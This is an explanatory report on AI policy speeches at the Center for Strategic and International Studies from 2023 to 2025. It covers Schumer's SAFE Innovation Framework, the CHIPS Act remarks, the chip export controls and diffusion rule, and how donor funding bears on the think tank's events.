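# AI policy launches and keynotes at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2023 to 2025

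## CSIS and why officials speak there

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a bipartisan, nonprofit think tank in Washington that writes about national security for policymakers. Between 2023 and 2025, the Senate majority leader, Commerce Department officials and White House advisers to two presidents spoke there about artificial intelligence (AI). Some announced new policies, and others explained policies the government had already published, sometimes only a day earlier.

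### The institution

Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded CSIS at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became independent in 1987, according to CSIS. It has more than 275 full-time staff. Thomas Pritzker, executive chairman of the hotel company Hyatt during these years, has chaired the board of trustees since 2015. John Hamre was president and chief executive from 2000 until 2026, when General Joseph Dunford succeeded him. CSIS's *Board of Trustees & Counselors* lists former officials such as William Daley, a former commerce secretary, and financiers such as Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater.

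CSIS's *Ethics & Accountability* explains that every commission CSIS assembles has a Republican and a Democratic co-chair, because CSIS believes no American policy lasts without bipartisan support.

CSIS's AI work is recent. In April 2022 it hired Gregory C. Allen to direct a new AI Governance Project (CSIS, 2022). Allen had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he oversaw the Defense Department's AI strategy, developed ways of governing military AI, and met foreign governments and militaries, including China's. On 3 April 2023, eleven weeks before Senator Chuck Schumer gave his speech on AI legislation at CSIS, the think tank announced the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, now the Wadhwani AI Center, with Allen as founding director (CSIS, 2023). Romesh Wadhwani, a CSIS trustee who had spent decades founding and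 leading software and AI companies, committed $5 million to fund it. The centre hosted most of the AI events that followed, and Allen moderated them.

### The agencies and their tools

Many of the speakers worked for the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and also restricts some of its trade. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles those restrictions by writing and enforcing export controls. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and measurement methods. NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology.

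An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Export controls are rules that forbid companies to send certain goods or technology abroad, or that require a licence first. For AI, the goods are advanced chips and the machines that make them. Companies apply for a licence to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. For some buyers, BIS declares a "presumption of denial" in advance, so sellers know an application is likely to fail. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that sellers may supply only under licence. Alan Estevez, who led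 BIS under Biden, disliked hearing the list called a blacklist, because a company on it may still be able to buy less advanced equipment.

The rule of 7 October 2022 combined several such tools against China's chip industry. Estevez described them in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). BIS restricted the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers, the machines that make the most advanced chips, and the parts China might use to build those machines itself. It restricted Americans from helping run the most advanced Chinese production lines. It also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. A Chinese company could therefore no longer design a top AI chip and have TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, produce it.

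According to Allen's account for CSIS (2025), these controls reversed nearly thirty years of trade policy and still missed some of their goals. Nvidia kept selling slightly weaker chips to Chinese customers, and BIS judged those chips "nearly comparable" for training AI models. The government widened the controls in October 2023 and issued major updates in December 2024 and January 2025. Officials had much to explain in public because the rules were complex and often revised.

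### How an event works

Someone senior at CSIS introduces the guest, who gives a speech, talks with a moderator, or does both. Sometimes the audience asks questions. Pritzker introduced Schumer, and Navin Girishankar, president of CSIS's Economic Security and Technology Department, welcomed Estevez in January 2025 as a "former colleague" (CSIS, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, 2025). People move between the think tank and the government often enough that host and guest may already know each other well.

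CSIS streams these events, posts the video and a transcript, and often reuses the material in a podcast. For example, CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page lists Schumer's event and its transcript on 21 June 2023, then a podcast episode about his "AI vision" two days later. The transcripts are useful but rough. CSIS tells readers of the Schumer transcript to check quotations against the recording, and the transcript of Estevez's January 2025 talk has the wrong year at the top.

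Officials are drawn to these events because the audience already includes the people who will interpret the policy for everyone else. Estevez was open about this at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. "Since I have the national press sitting in front of me," he said, he would clear up a few things. He disputed the claim that BIS approved 95 percent of licences for China, putting the figure nearer 67 percent. He also addressed the complaint that BIS had only one export control officer in Beijing, which was true, but he argued that this officer drew on the rest of the government and on allies.

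The drawback for officials is that the audience can challenge them. Reporters from the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* questioned Estevez that morning. One asked what BIS would change if it were writing the rule again, and he conceded that the restriction on Americans had surprised many people and that clarification was on its way. He said he had not meant to go after "the billing clerk". A scholar from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace then asked whether BIS weighed the damage to China's civilian economy. Estevez went further than a summary of the rule would have, replying that the damage might be a consideration but that national security would override it.

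Hosting officials brings CSIS attention and access, and occasionally a distinguished audience for its own advice. On 6 December 2022 Estevez, the head of BIS, joined Allen and William Reinsch, a CSIS trade specialist, to present a CSIS report on how AI could help BIS catch smugglers, according to CSIS's *Improving Export Controls Enforcement Using Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Estevez was helping to publicise a report whose title described better enforcement technology as "needed" at his own agency.

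### Launches and follow-ups

A launch event makes a policy, plan or decision public for the first time. Schumer, for example, used his CSIS speech to present his SAFE Innovation Framework, an outline for AI legislation. At a follow-up event, an official explains or defends something already published. For example, on 13 January 2025 BIS released its AI diffusion rule, which covers worldwide exports of AI chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Estevez was at CSIS the next afternoon, according to the event page, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2025).

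Policy launches at CSIS are easy to confuse afterwards with talks about policies released elsewhere, because videos of both show well-known officials discussing major policies. The White House released both Executive Order 14110 and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme of 23 July 2025, and officials later discussed them at CSIS. Whether a policy was launched at CSIS also doesn't indicate whether it has legal force. Schumer's framework, launched there, was not binding, whereas the diffusion rule that Estevez came to defend was a regulation.

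Before Schumer spoke, Pritzker told the audience that CSIS's bipartisan standing and its focus on national security were "why Senator Schumer chose CSIS", according to the transcript from CSIS (2023). This is the host's own account, but it is plausible, since Schumer wanted Republican votes and said that AI should lie outside the usual partisan fights. Pritzker also gave a second explanation, perhaps without intending to, which is that Schumer already knew people at CSIS. Before the pandemic, he had come to a small private dinner there about quantum computing and had listened closely to the researchers.

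### Other stages in Washington

Bipartisan standing cannot fully explain why officials speak at CSIS, because the same officials presented the same policies elsewhere. Estevez explained the October 2022 chip controls at CNAS on 27 October, almost six weeks before the CSIS event on enforcement. On 7 December 2023 he spoke at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in a nearly identical format. CSET's *Discussion with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez* lists historical background from a fellow, opening remarks, a moderated conversation and a livestream. The Export Practitioner (2023), a trade magazine, printed excerpts that month.

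Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, also spoke at Georgetown, where in February 2023 she set out her vision for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. The Hoya, the university's student newspaper, reported that she called for industry to help train 100,000 new technicians within a decade and for universities to triple the number of graduates in chip-related fields.

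Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, discussed Executive Order 14110 at the Carnegie Endowment on 14 November 2023, two weeks after Biden signed it. Her prepared remarks, in Cuéllar and Prabhakar (2023), *The Future of AI Governance*, placed the order within a wider strategy and highlighted some of the order's instructions, including one for NIST to develop ways to test whether AI models are safe and effective. Her successor under Trump, Michael Kratsios, likewise spoke at Meridian, a Washington centre for diplomacy, on 24 July 2025, the day after the AI Action Plan appeared. Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) summarises his case for exporting complete packages of American AI, from hardware to applications. He appeared at CSIS six days later.

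CSIS was one of several venues where officials presented their policies, and not always the first. The CSIS transcript of a follow-up event may therefore contain an argument that the official had already tried out on another audience.

### Who pays

In fiscal year 2012, CSIS had operating revenue of $33.2 million. Companies and foundations each supplied 27 percent, governments 21 percent and individuals 11 percent, and the rest came from the endowment and other sources. *Heavy Hitters, Deep Pockets*, the article that reported these shares, criticized CSIS for not publicly naming its donors.

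CSIS now names its donors, and its *Our Donors* introduces a list of everyone who gave $5,000 or more in fiscal year 2025. The lists for each type of donor are undated and give ranges rather than exact sums. *Corporations* puts Amazon and the chip designer Qualcomm in the top range, at $250,000 and up. Google, Microsoft and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Nvidia and Meta gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Several of these companies gain or lose a great deal depending on which exports the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts.

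Some of the governments do too. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all important to the chip supply chain, are in the top band of CSIS's *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* list. The United States is also in that band, so U.S. officials who speak at CSIS work for one of its larger funders. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* list shows the Wadhwani Foundation and the Pritzker family's foundation at $250,000 or more.

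Critics argue that such money buys influence. The New York Times reported in 2014 that more than a dozen Washington research groups had taken tens of millions of dollars from foreign governments while pressing American officials for policies that often matched the donors' wishes. The newspaper's *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence* (2016) examined corporate money and included CSIS among its cases.

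The case involved General Atomics, which makes military drones and gave CSIS money. A CSIS report recommended easing the limits on drone exports, and its author, Sam Brannen, then set up meetings with Defense Department officials and congressional staff to push the recommendations. CSIS made the same argument at a conference at its headquarters, with senior Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps officials on the programme, according to passages quoted in *NYT Reveals Think Tank It's Cited for Years to Be Corrupt*, by the media-criticism group FAIR. CorpWatch's *General Atomics Funded U.S. Think Tank That Promoted Increased Drone Exports* notes that a year after the report, the United States said it would allow drone sales to the United Arab Emirates. A public event with officials on stage was therefore one of the ways a donor's preferred policy got a hearing, though none of this proves that the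 money shaped the advice or that the advice changed the policy.

Hamre answered that the General Atomics money "was not project-based support" and that CSIS does not lobby. Under its written policy, CSIS represents no government, company or private interest before the US government, has conflict-of-interest rules, and leaves its scholars free to reach any conclusion that honest analysis supports. CSIS says officials listen because its scholars have a reputation for objective work. In *Financial Information*, CSIS also promises to disclose support for a specific project on the relevant publication or event page. By contrast, about 40 percent of leading foreign policy think tanks name no donors at all, according to *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), a release from the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank critical of American military intervention.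 Disclosure lets an outsider see who paid, but not what a scholar would have written, or whom CSIS would have invited, without the money.

CSIS disclosed the sponsor of its 9 December 2024 conference, as promised. Its *International AI Policy* (2024) states that the Japanese telecommunications company NTT Corporation supported the event, but does not give the amount. Abhijit Dubey, chief executive of the subsidiary NTT DATA, gave a keynote on putting AI policy into practice and on AI infrastructure. Another NTT DATA executive sat on the panel about corporate codes of conduct, and an NTT technology director joined officials from the Energy and Commerce departments on the panel about energy and data centres. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, spoke that afternoon.

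The sponsor's group filled three speaking places, including a keynote, on the same programme as the White House. Nothing on the programme suggests that NTT had any say over Buchanan's remarks, and a large technology company has relevant things to say about data centres. The December 2022 enforcement event, on the use of AI by BIS, was similar on a smaller scale, as one of its two sponsors was the AI company Accrete.AI.

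Aalok Mehta, who led policy on responsible AI at Google and had earlier overseen domestic policy at OpenAI, also spoke on the codes-of-conduct panel. Eleven months later, CSIS (2025) named him director of the Wadhwani AI Center. In April 2026, Allen announced on CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* that he was leaving CSIS, and Mehta took over as the podcast's host.

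## Schumer launches the SAFE Innovation Framework, June 2023

On 21 June 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, presented at CSIS a framework of problems that AI legislation should address and a process by which the Senate would write that legislation. CSIS's invitation had promised that he would "reveal" the framework, so the event was a launch, but he did not present a bill. The handout from his office, Schumer's *SAFE Innovation Framework*, is a single page of objectives with no legal text.

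Other members of Congress already had bills. In May, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch had proposed a federal commission to oversee digital platforms and AI providers, and in the week of the speech, House members introduced a bill for a 20-member commission to study AI, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). The law firm Mintz, in *Advancing the SAFE Innovation in the AI Age Framework* (2023), counted five AI bills introduced that June. Unlike these bills' sponsors, Schumer controlled what reached the Senate floor.

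### The framework

SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Schumer called innovation, the fifth part, the "North Star". He argued that if people think AI is unsafe, they will turn against it and progress will slow or stop, so guardrails protect innovation. This argument is convenient for a politician who wants support from both industry and its critics, but it doesn't help decide whether to adopt a rule that makes AI safer and also slows its progress.

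Schumer mostly asked questions about innovation itself. He asked how AI developers should balance competition with collaboration, and whether, and how much, the government should tax or spend to encourage them. He also asked how to balance private and open AI systems, and how smaller companies could get a chance against the few big ones.

Schumer used "security" to cover both the misuse of American AI by foreign adversaries or domestic groups and the disruption of jobs. He expected the disruption to start with low-paid workers and reach people with advanced degrees in law, banking and software. He compared AI to globalization, which he said had raised overall wealth but sent tens of millions of jobs overseas while Congress was far too slow to help.

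Accountability concerned how companies behave. Schumer worried about firms that track children, exploit people with addictions or money troubles, or let racial bias into hiring, and about musicians and writers whose work others use without credit or payment. He wanted rules for how companies develop, audit and deploy AI, and he wanted some practices banned, though he did not specify which. He used "foundations" to mean democracy, above all elections. He expected campaigns to use fabricated but believable footage of candidates as early as 2024, and he warned that if America did not set norms for AI, the Chinese Communist Party would.

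Schumer thought explainability might be the hardest and most important part of the framework. He wanted a user who gets an unexpected answer from an AI system to be able to find out, in simple terms, where it came from and why the system gave it rather than another. He saw two obstacles. Even experts do not always know why the algorithms produce the answers they do. The algorithms are also the developers' most valuable intellectual property, so forcing companies to publish them would hurt innovation and help adversaries. Yet he said that without explanations, Congress might not achieve its other goals, such as holding companies accountable.

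Schumer proposed requiring companies to build a system that explains answers to ordinary users without exposing the inner workings. This would legally require companies to solve an open research problem, as Schumer more or less admitted when he asked companies and experts to find the method. The handout sets the much easier goal of determining what information the government needs from AI developers and what the public needs to know about a system. A company can disclose its training data or test results even if it can't explain any of the system's answers.

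### Forums beside the committees

Schumer argued against relying on hearings because senators make opening statements and then ask questions for five minutes each, on different issues, and by the time Congress acts the technology has changed. He proposed a series of AI Insight Forums, at which developers, executives, scientists, labor and civil rights advocates and national security experts, including some skeptics, would argue around one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months", while senators mainly listened.

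The prepared text, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, has ten topics for the forums:

- asking the right questions
- AI innovation
- copyright and intellectual property
- use cases and risk management
- the workforce
- national security
- guarding against doomsday scenarios
- AI's role in the social world
- transparency, explainability and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend)
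- privacy and liability

Committees would still write the bills. Schumer said he had asked their chairs the week before to look for common ground with their senior Republicans. To lead the effort, he had formed a group with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The handout describes it as a gang of "non-committee chairs". That made the group easier to keep bipartisan, but it also meant that the senators who learned most from the forums would have to persuade others to act on what they had learned.

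On 13 June, the four had already held the first of three senators-only briefings, on the current state of AI. The last was to be a classified session on national security. Schumer called the whole plan "exceedingly ambitious" and warned that success was not guaranteed.

### The exchange with Allen

Gregory C. Allen of CSIS then had time to ask Schumer a few questions, and CSIS's transcript shows none from the audience. When Allen asked how he had developed the framework, Schumer said that he and his staff had talked to probably more than 100 groups before settling on it. He said they were confident they had the right questions but did not yet have all the answers.

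Allen also asked about other countries. Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament and co-author of the EU AI Act, had spoken in the same room about a year earlier, and the Parliament had approved its draft of the Act a week before Schumer's speech. Schumer said that no foreign proposal had captured the world's imagination, that most had been "quite quick", and that the rest of the world would follow a good American one. The remark about speed is odd, since Europeans had been working on their law for at least a year and Schumer was about to promise his own in less time. He said that in China, President Xi and a few others could simply decide what was needed, whereas Americans would have to build a consensus, which would be harder but would give a better result.

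On competition, Schumer said that two or three companies should not dominate while everyone else is shut out. (In the transcript he says that some of this "relates to OpenAI", but he probably meant open AI systems, which he had discussed in the speech.) When Allen asked when legislation would come, Schumer refused to set a deadline but ruled out both weeks and years, saying "Months would be the proper timeline." This was the most specific commitment of the day. Allen did not ask which practices a law would forbid or which agency would enforce it, so those questions went unanswered.

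### From the forums to the roadmap

The first forum met on 13 September 2023 and the ninth, on national security, on 6 December. Between those dates, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 without waiting for Congress. More than 150 experts took part in the forums, and the topics had changed slightly since June. Elections had their own forum, copyright was added to the one on transparency and explainability, and "doomsday scenarios" was renamed "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

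On 15 May 2024 the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the roadmap. They were most definite about funding, and wanted federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year, a figure they took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They also backed funding for the US AI Safety Institute and for better computers and data analysis at BIS, the export control bureau. In some recommendations they named bills, such as the CREATE AI Act, which would establish in law a shared national research resource for AI.

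The group was much more tentative about rules for companies. It supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, but it asked committees to consider whether new liability standards were needed and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before a model's release. The position on explainability had weakened most. In June 2023 Schumer had said that Congress needed to require companies to explain their systems' answers, but eleven months later his group suggested that committees "explore if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".

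Schumer had also dropped the idea of a single comprehensive law. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported him saying at a conference earlier that month that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan". Committees would pass separate bills as they became ready. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* (Senate Democrats), he said he hoped to pass legislation by the end of 2024 and pointed to three bipartisan bills on AI and elections that the Rules Committee was taking up that day.

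### Critics from both directions

Critics objected to the choice of participants and to how little the meetings produced. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described months of closed-door meetings that had produced few explicit calls for guardrails. The senators did publish the participants' names and links to their written statements, but outsiders cannot check how the discussions went.

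The published lists partly support the complaint about industry. Of the 31 people listed for the first forum, at least 17 ran, worked for or had once run technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. Three led unions. Miller and colleagues noted that Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive, was one of only two people invited to more than one forum. But the balance varied by subject. The workforce forum had five union officials and four people from companies.

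Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, had attended the first forum, but she still thought the roadmap's focus on innovation and industry "overshadows the real-world harms that could result from AI systems", according to The Hill. The Hill also reported that, apart from spending, the roadmap left most matters to committees and the private sector.

The free-market R Street Institute had feared the opposite in *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking*. It read the 2023 speech as a broad plan for regulation and a move toward "permission slip" rules, under which developers need approval before they act. The roadmap should therefore have reassured R Street more than Wiley. Both readings of the speech were possible because Schumer had named many goals but few ways to achieve them.

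Schumer answered that the forums had been balanced. He said the people who build AI had to be heard, and that leaders from civil rights, labor and the creative industries had sat next to them. According to FedScoop, he responded to the criticism about vagueness by telling reporters that the group was never supposed to replace the committees. That fairly describes how the Senate works, and it also meant that the roadmap's value would depend on what the committees did with it.

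### What Congress did next

Soon afterwards Schumer convened the committee chairs and urged them to send the full Senate bills on bias, deepfakes, worker protection and other subjects, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Schumer lost control of its agenda.

Congress has since passed narrower measures. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, for example, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, a problem the roadmap had raised. But in late November 2026, more than three years after Schumer said the work would take months, senators were still debating how to write a general AI law. Mintz had recognized this risk in its June 2023 newsletter, which recalled the push for a federal privacy law in the late 2010s. That push produced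 many proposals, but none won enough support from both parties.

The most detailed attempt came from the House. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act to collect comments before introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The 269-page draft would override some state AI laws, which the Trump administration also wanted, and included cybersecurity standards, measures against catastrophic risks, and provisions on the workforce, education and research. Unlike Schumer's framework, it contained specific clauses that opponents could criticize, and within ten days groups representing industry, civil society and labor had come out against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan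 AI regulation bill* (2026).

Some of the senators Schumer had named at CSIS were still trying to pass AI legislation. In September 2026, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a separate safety bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that those talks were at a standstill two weeks later, and that both senators said the committee would not act before the November election.

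Democrats won both chambers in that election, and AI became an issue in the contest for Senate Democratic leader. Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked the next majority leader to have a plan for AI regulation from the first day, and suggested a select committee on AI with its own powers and resources, which Schumer's group of four never had.

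Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both parties, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026). He also promised to advance bipartisan bills that would make developers liable for the risks they create and require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies. The 2024 roadmap had left both liability and mandatory testing for committees to study. Any such bill would still need to get past President Trump, whose White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026).

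## Commerce officials on chips and export controls, 2024 and 2025

Schumer asked for new laws at CSIS, while the Commerce officials who spoke there discussed powers Congress had already given them. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, spoke in February 2024 about the CHIPS Act's funding for chip factories. Alan Estevez, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), spoke in January 2025 about export restrictions, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes.

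Commerce officials saw their chip and export control efforts as two halves of one policy. On an earlier visit to CSIS in December 2022, Estevez said that controls would "impede the Chinese for a number of years" and that the gap would grow if America also "played offense" by innovating, according to National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* (2022).

### Raimondo's 2030 cutoff

CSIS's *Investing in Leading-Edge Technology* (2024), the invitation to Raimondo's speech of 26 February, described it as "a major policy address", although the title called it an update. CSIS's Renewing American Innovation project hosted the speech, not the Wadhwani AI Center. Most of the speech reported progress, but Raimondo also announced that Commerce would prioritize chip projects that could be operational by 2030 and refuse those that would start later. She thought it irresponsible to fund a factory 10 or 12 years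 away if that meant turning down one that could open that year. In the transcript, CSIS's *Secretary Raimondo* (2024), she says no to the later projects "for now", a phrase missing from the prepared text that Commerce published.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had to choose among applicants because they wanted far more money than was available. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and Commerce planned to spend about $28 billion of it on leading-edge chips, the most advanced generation. Leading-edge companies alone had asked for more than $70 billion, so they could get at most about 40% of what they wanted. Commerce had received more than 600 statements of interest from companies of all sizes, and Raimondo said a significant majority would get nothing. She joked that chief executives asked for billions, were told they would be lucky to get half, and later learned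 they would get less than that.

Raimondo argued that AI had made the programme more urgent. She said generative AI was barely discussed when the work on chips began, and now it took tens of thousands of leading-edge chips to train one large language model. America made none of those chips. She said a country can't lead in AI unless it leads in making them. That can't be literally true given her next claim, that America led in both chip design and language models.

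She made a better argument later, when Charles Wessner, a CSIS senior adviser, asked what would happen if the programme failed. She said America would then depend on a couple of Asian countries for every chip behind its AI, including AI for military equipment and nuclear simulation. That risk justifies making some chips at home as insurance, but it doesn't establish how many.

### The 20 percent goal

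A year earlier, Raimondo's goal had been two large clusters of factories for leading-edge logic chips, which process data rather than store it. She now expected to exceed that, and said the investments would put the United States on track to make roughly 20 percent of the world's supply of these chips by the end of the decade, up from zero. The Commerce Department treated both the percentage and the 2030 cutoff as news in *One Year Later*, a post it published the following week.

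In the prepared text, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo "anticipates" reaching 20 percent, but on stage she said more firmly that "we're going to go from zero to 20 percent".

Wessner called 20 percent "a big number" and asked whether the money was enough. He said TSMC had spent $30 billion on its own facilities the year before, and China's national chip fund had spent $41 billion. Raimondo said the money was enough for this goal, though the country might need a second CHIPS Act later. She didn't think America had to match China dollar for dollar, because the biggest buyers and designers of advanced chips are American and tax credits would supplement the grants.

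Wessner was a friendly questioner who began by asking where he could sign up, and the transcript shows no audience questions. Nobody asked what would count as leading-edge in 2030. The question matters because TSMC introduces its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan, so an Arizona factory planned as leading-edge can be a generation behind by the time it opens.

The deadline for the goal is 2030. TSMC began volume production of advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, so US output is no longer zero. Raimondo had said that keeping skilled immigrants was a concern that kept her up at night, and the Arizona project shows why. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CSIS in December 2025 that about two-thirds of the audience was Taiwanese when he gave a speech at the TSMC site.

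Michael Schmidt, who ran the CHIPS Program Office, also spoke at CSIS, at an event on supply chains among allies. Samsung supported the event, according to CSIS's *Promoting Semiconductor “Friendshoring”*, and Samsung executive Mark Lippert, who was also a non-resident adviser to CSIS, gave opening remarks. Schmidt's office awarded money to Samsung, among other companies.

### Estevez explains the chip rules

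Estevez's follow-up event on 14 January 2025 came a day after the AI diffusion rule and six days before the Biden administration ended. He made no formal announcement, but he told a reporter that two more rules would come out the next day, one on biotechnology and one on compliance in the chip trade.

Gregory Allen asked Estevez to go through the rules since October 2022, and he described a series of corrections. The first rule had limited a chip's speed and the rate at which its interconnect exchanges data with other chips. "We didn't get the parameter exactly right," he said. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Nvidia responded by designing two chips, the A800 and H800, with interconnect speeds of 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, under the limit of 600.

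Estevez admitted that he had never made a semiconductor and that hardly anyone on his team had. He learned from engineers in the CHIPS office and from companies such as Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* gives 17 October 2023 as the date BIS tightened the rules. BIS began to consider total processing power and added the A800 and H800 to the controlled list. Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the new line, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

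Chinese manufacturers then worked around the limits on equipment. They couldn't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, so they used older machines and printed each layer in several passes. TSMC had tried this technique, called multi-patterning, in the 2010s. It ruins enough chips that it would bankrupt an ordinary business, but a subsidised factory can absorb the losses. BIS made further adjustments on 2 December 2024. Estevez said it had also put 120 Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, to deny them the parts they needed to copy foreign machines.

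### How the diffusion rule was meant to work

The earlier rules had mainly concerned China. The diffusion rule covered the rest of the world, because Chinese companies could also smuggle chips through other countries, use American models in foreign data centres or steal model weights. Allen had explained the details a day earlier in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast episode. He counted in equivalents of the H100, then one of Nvidia's best chips:

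- The United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain and Japan, could buy as many as they liked.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy none.
- Any other country could buy 50,000, or 100,000 if it agreed with Washington to break with China on AI technology.

For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 100,000 H100s in one data centre in Tennessee.

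Companies could go beyond a country's quota by becoming "verified end users". Microsoft, for example, could build a larger data centre in Kenya if it met security standards against theft and smuggling. It would also have to keep half its AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one country from the middle group. Allen saw this as a strong incentive for those countries to use American cloud companies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and a CSIS trustee, said the company could comply. Nvidia opposed the rule, but Allen pointed out that the company was already selling every chip TSMC could make for it, so the rule would affect where its chips went more than how many it sold.

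Estevez said that small buyers, such as a bank building its own server farm, wouldn't need a licence for up to 1,700 chips. Allen had earlier said that buyers under the same threshold would get a much faster licensing process. Estevez's version fits better with GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, which lists new or wider licence exceptions among the rule's changes.

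### Evidence that the controls worked

Estevez said that China would develop advanced AI models despite the controls and that anything BIS did was "a hurdle, a bump in the path". This modest claim is sensible but hard to disprove, since almost any amount of Chinese progress is compatible with it. Testing it would require knowing how much faster China would have progressed without the controls.

Allen, the moderator, offered some evidence. He said that DeepSeek, which he called China's best AI developer, had trained its latest model on H800s, and that its chief executive had named export controls as the company's biggest problem, ahead of money and staff. Allen had also heard that SMIC, Huawei's preferred manufacturer for its AI chips, was stuck below 20,000 wafers a month and that only 20 percent of the chips from that line worked. He concluded that the alternative to American AI chips was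 "no AI chips". Estevez agreed, but said he was always hesitant to claim success.

The SMIC figures came from one person who had talked to people in Huawei's supply chain, so they deserve some caution. The DeepSeek example mostly shows that the 2022 threshold was too loose. It can't show whether the 2023 threshold worked, because DeepSeek used chips that the 2022 rule had allowed. The chief executive's complaint is better evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its dependence on foreign chips to its customers and investors.

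On 20 January, six days after the event, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. R1 showed that a Chinese developer short of chips need not fall far behind, at least while it still had H800s to work with, but it didn't refute what Allen had said about Chinese chip factories.

Karen Freifeld of Reuters asked about Huawei, which seemed to have grown stronger despite years of controls. Estevez replied that controls were never meant to put a company out of business. Allen added that TSMC, not SMIC, had made the great majority of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips, and took this as a sign that the equipment controls were holding SMIC back. It was also a sign of a serious leak in the controls, because the 2022 rule was supposed to stop TSMC from making top AI chips for Chinese designers. Estevez said TSMC had worked with BIS to stop the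 leak.

By 2026 Estevez was saying openly that the controls would weaken with time. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that they still worked because China could not make comparable chips, so its companies had to link together more chips of lower quality, with worse software, spending more money and using more electricity. He also said there would be no point in controlling a chip once China could make one as good.

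### The objections

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Estevez answered that China had set out to build one in its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, long before the controls. He added that China had also become a major producer of electric cars, which America had never restricted. He conceded that the controls probably made Chinese leaders more certain that they were right, but said the intelligence he had read showed no sign of a faster pace. His examples show that China would have tried anyway, but not that Chinese companies would have bought as many Chinese chips if they could have had Nvidia's.

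An online questioner asked whether Raimondo was calling the BIS strategy foolish when she recently told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". Estevez said she had meant that investment at home mattered more, and that nobody argued harder for BIS's budget than she did. He compared his own job to running down an alley and throwing garbage cans behind him, which only helps if he keeps running.

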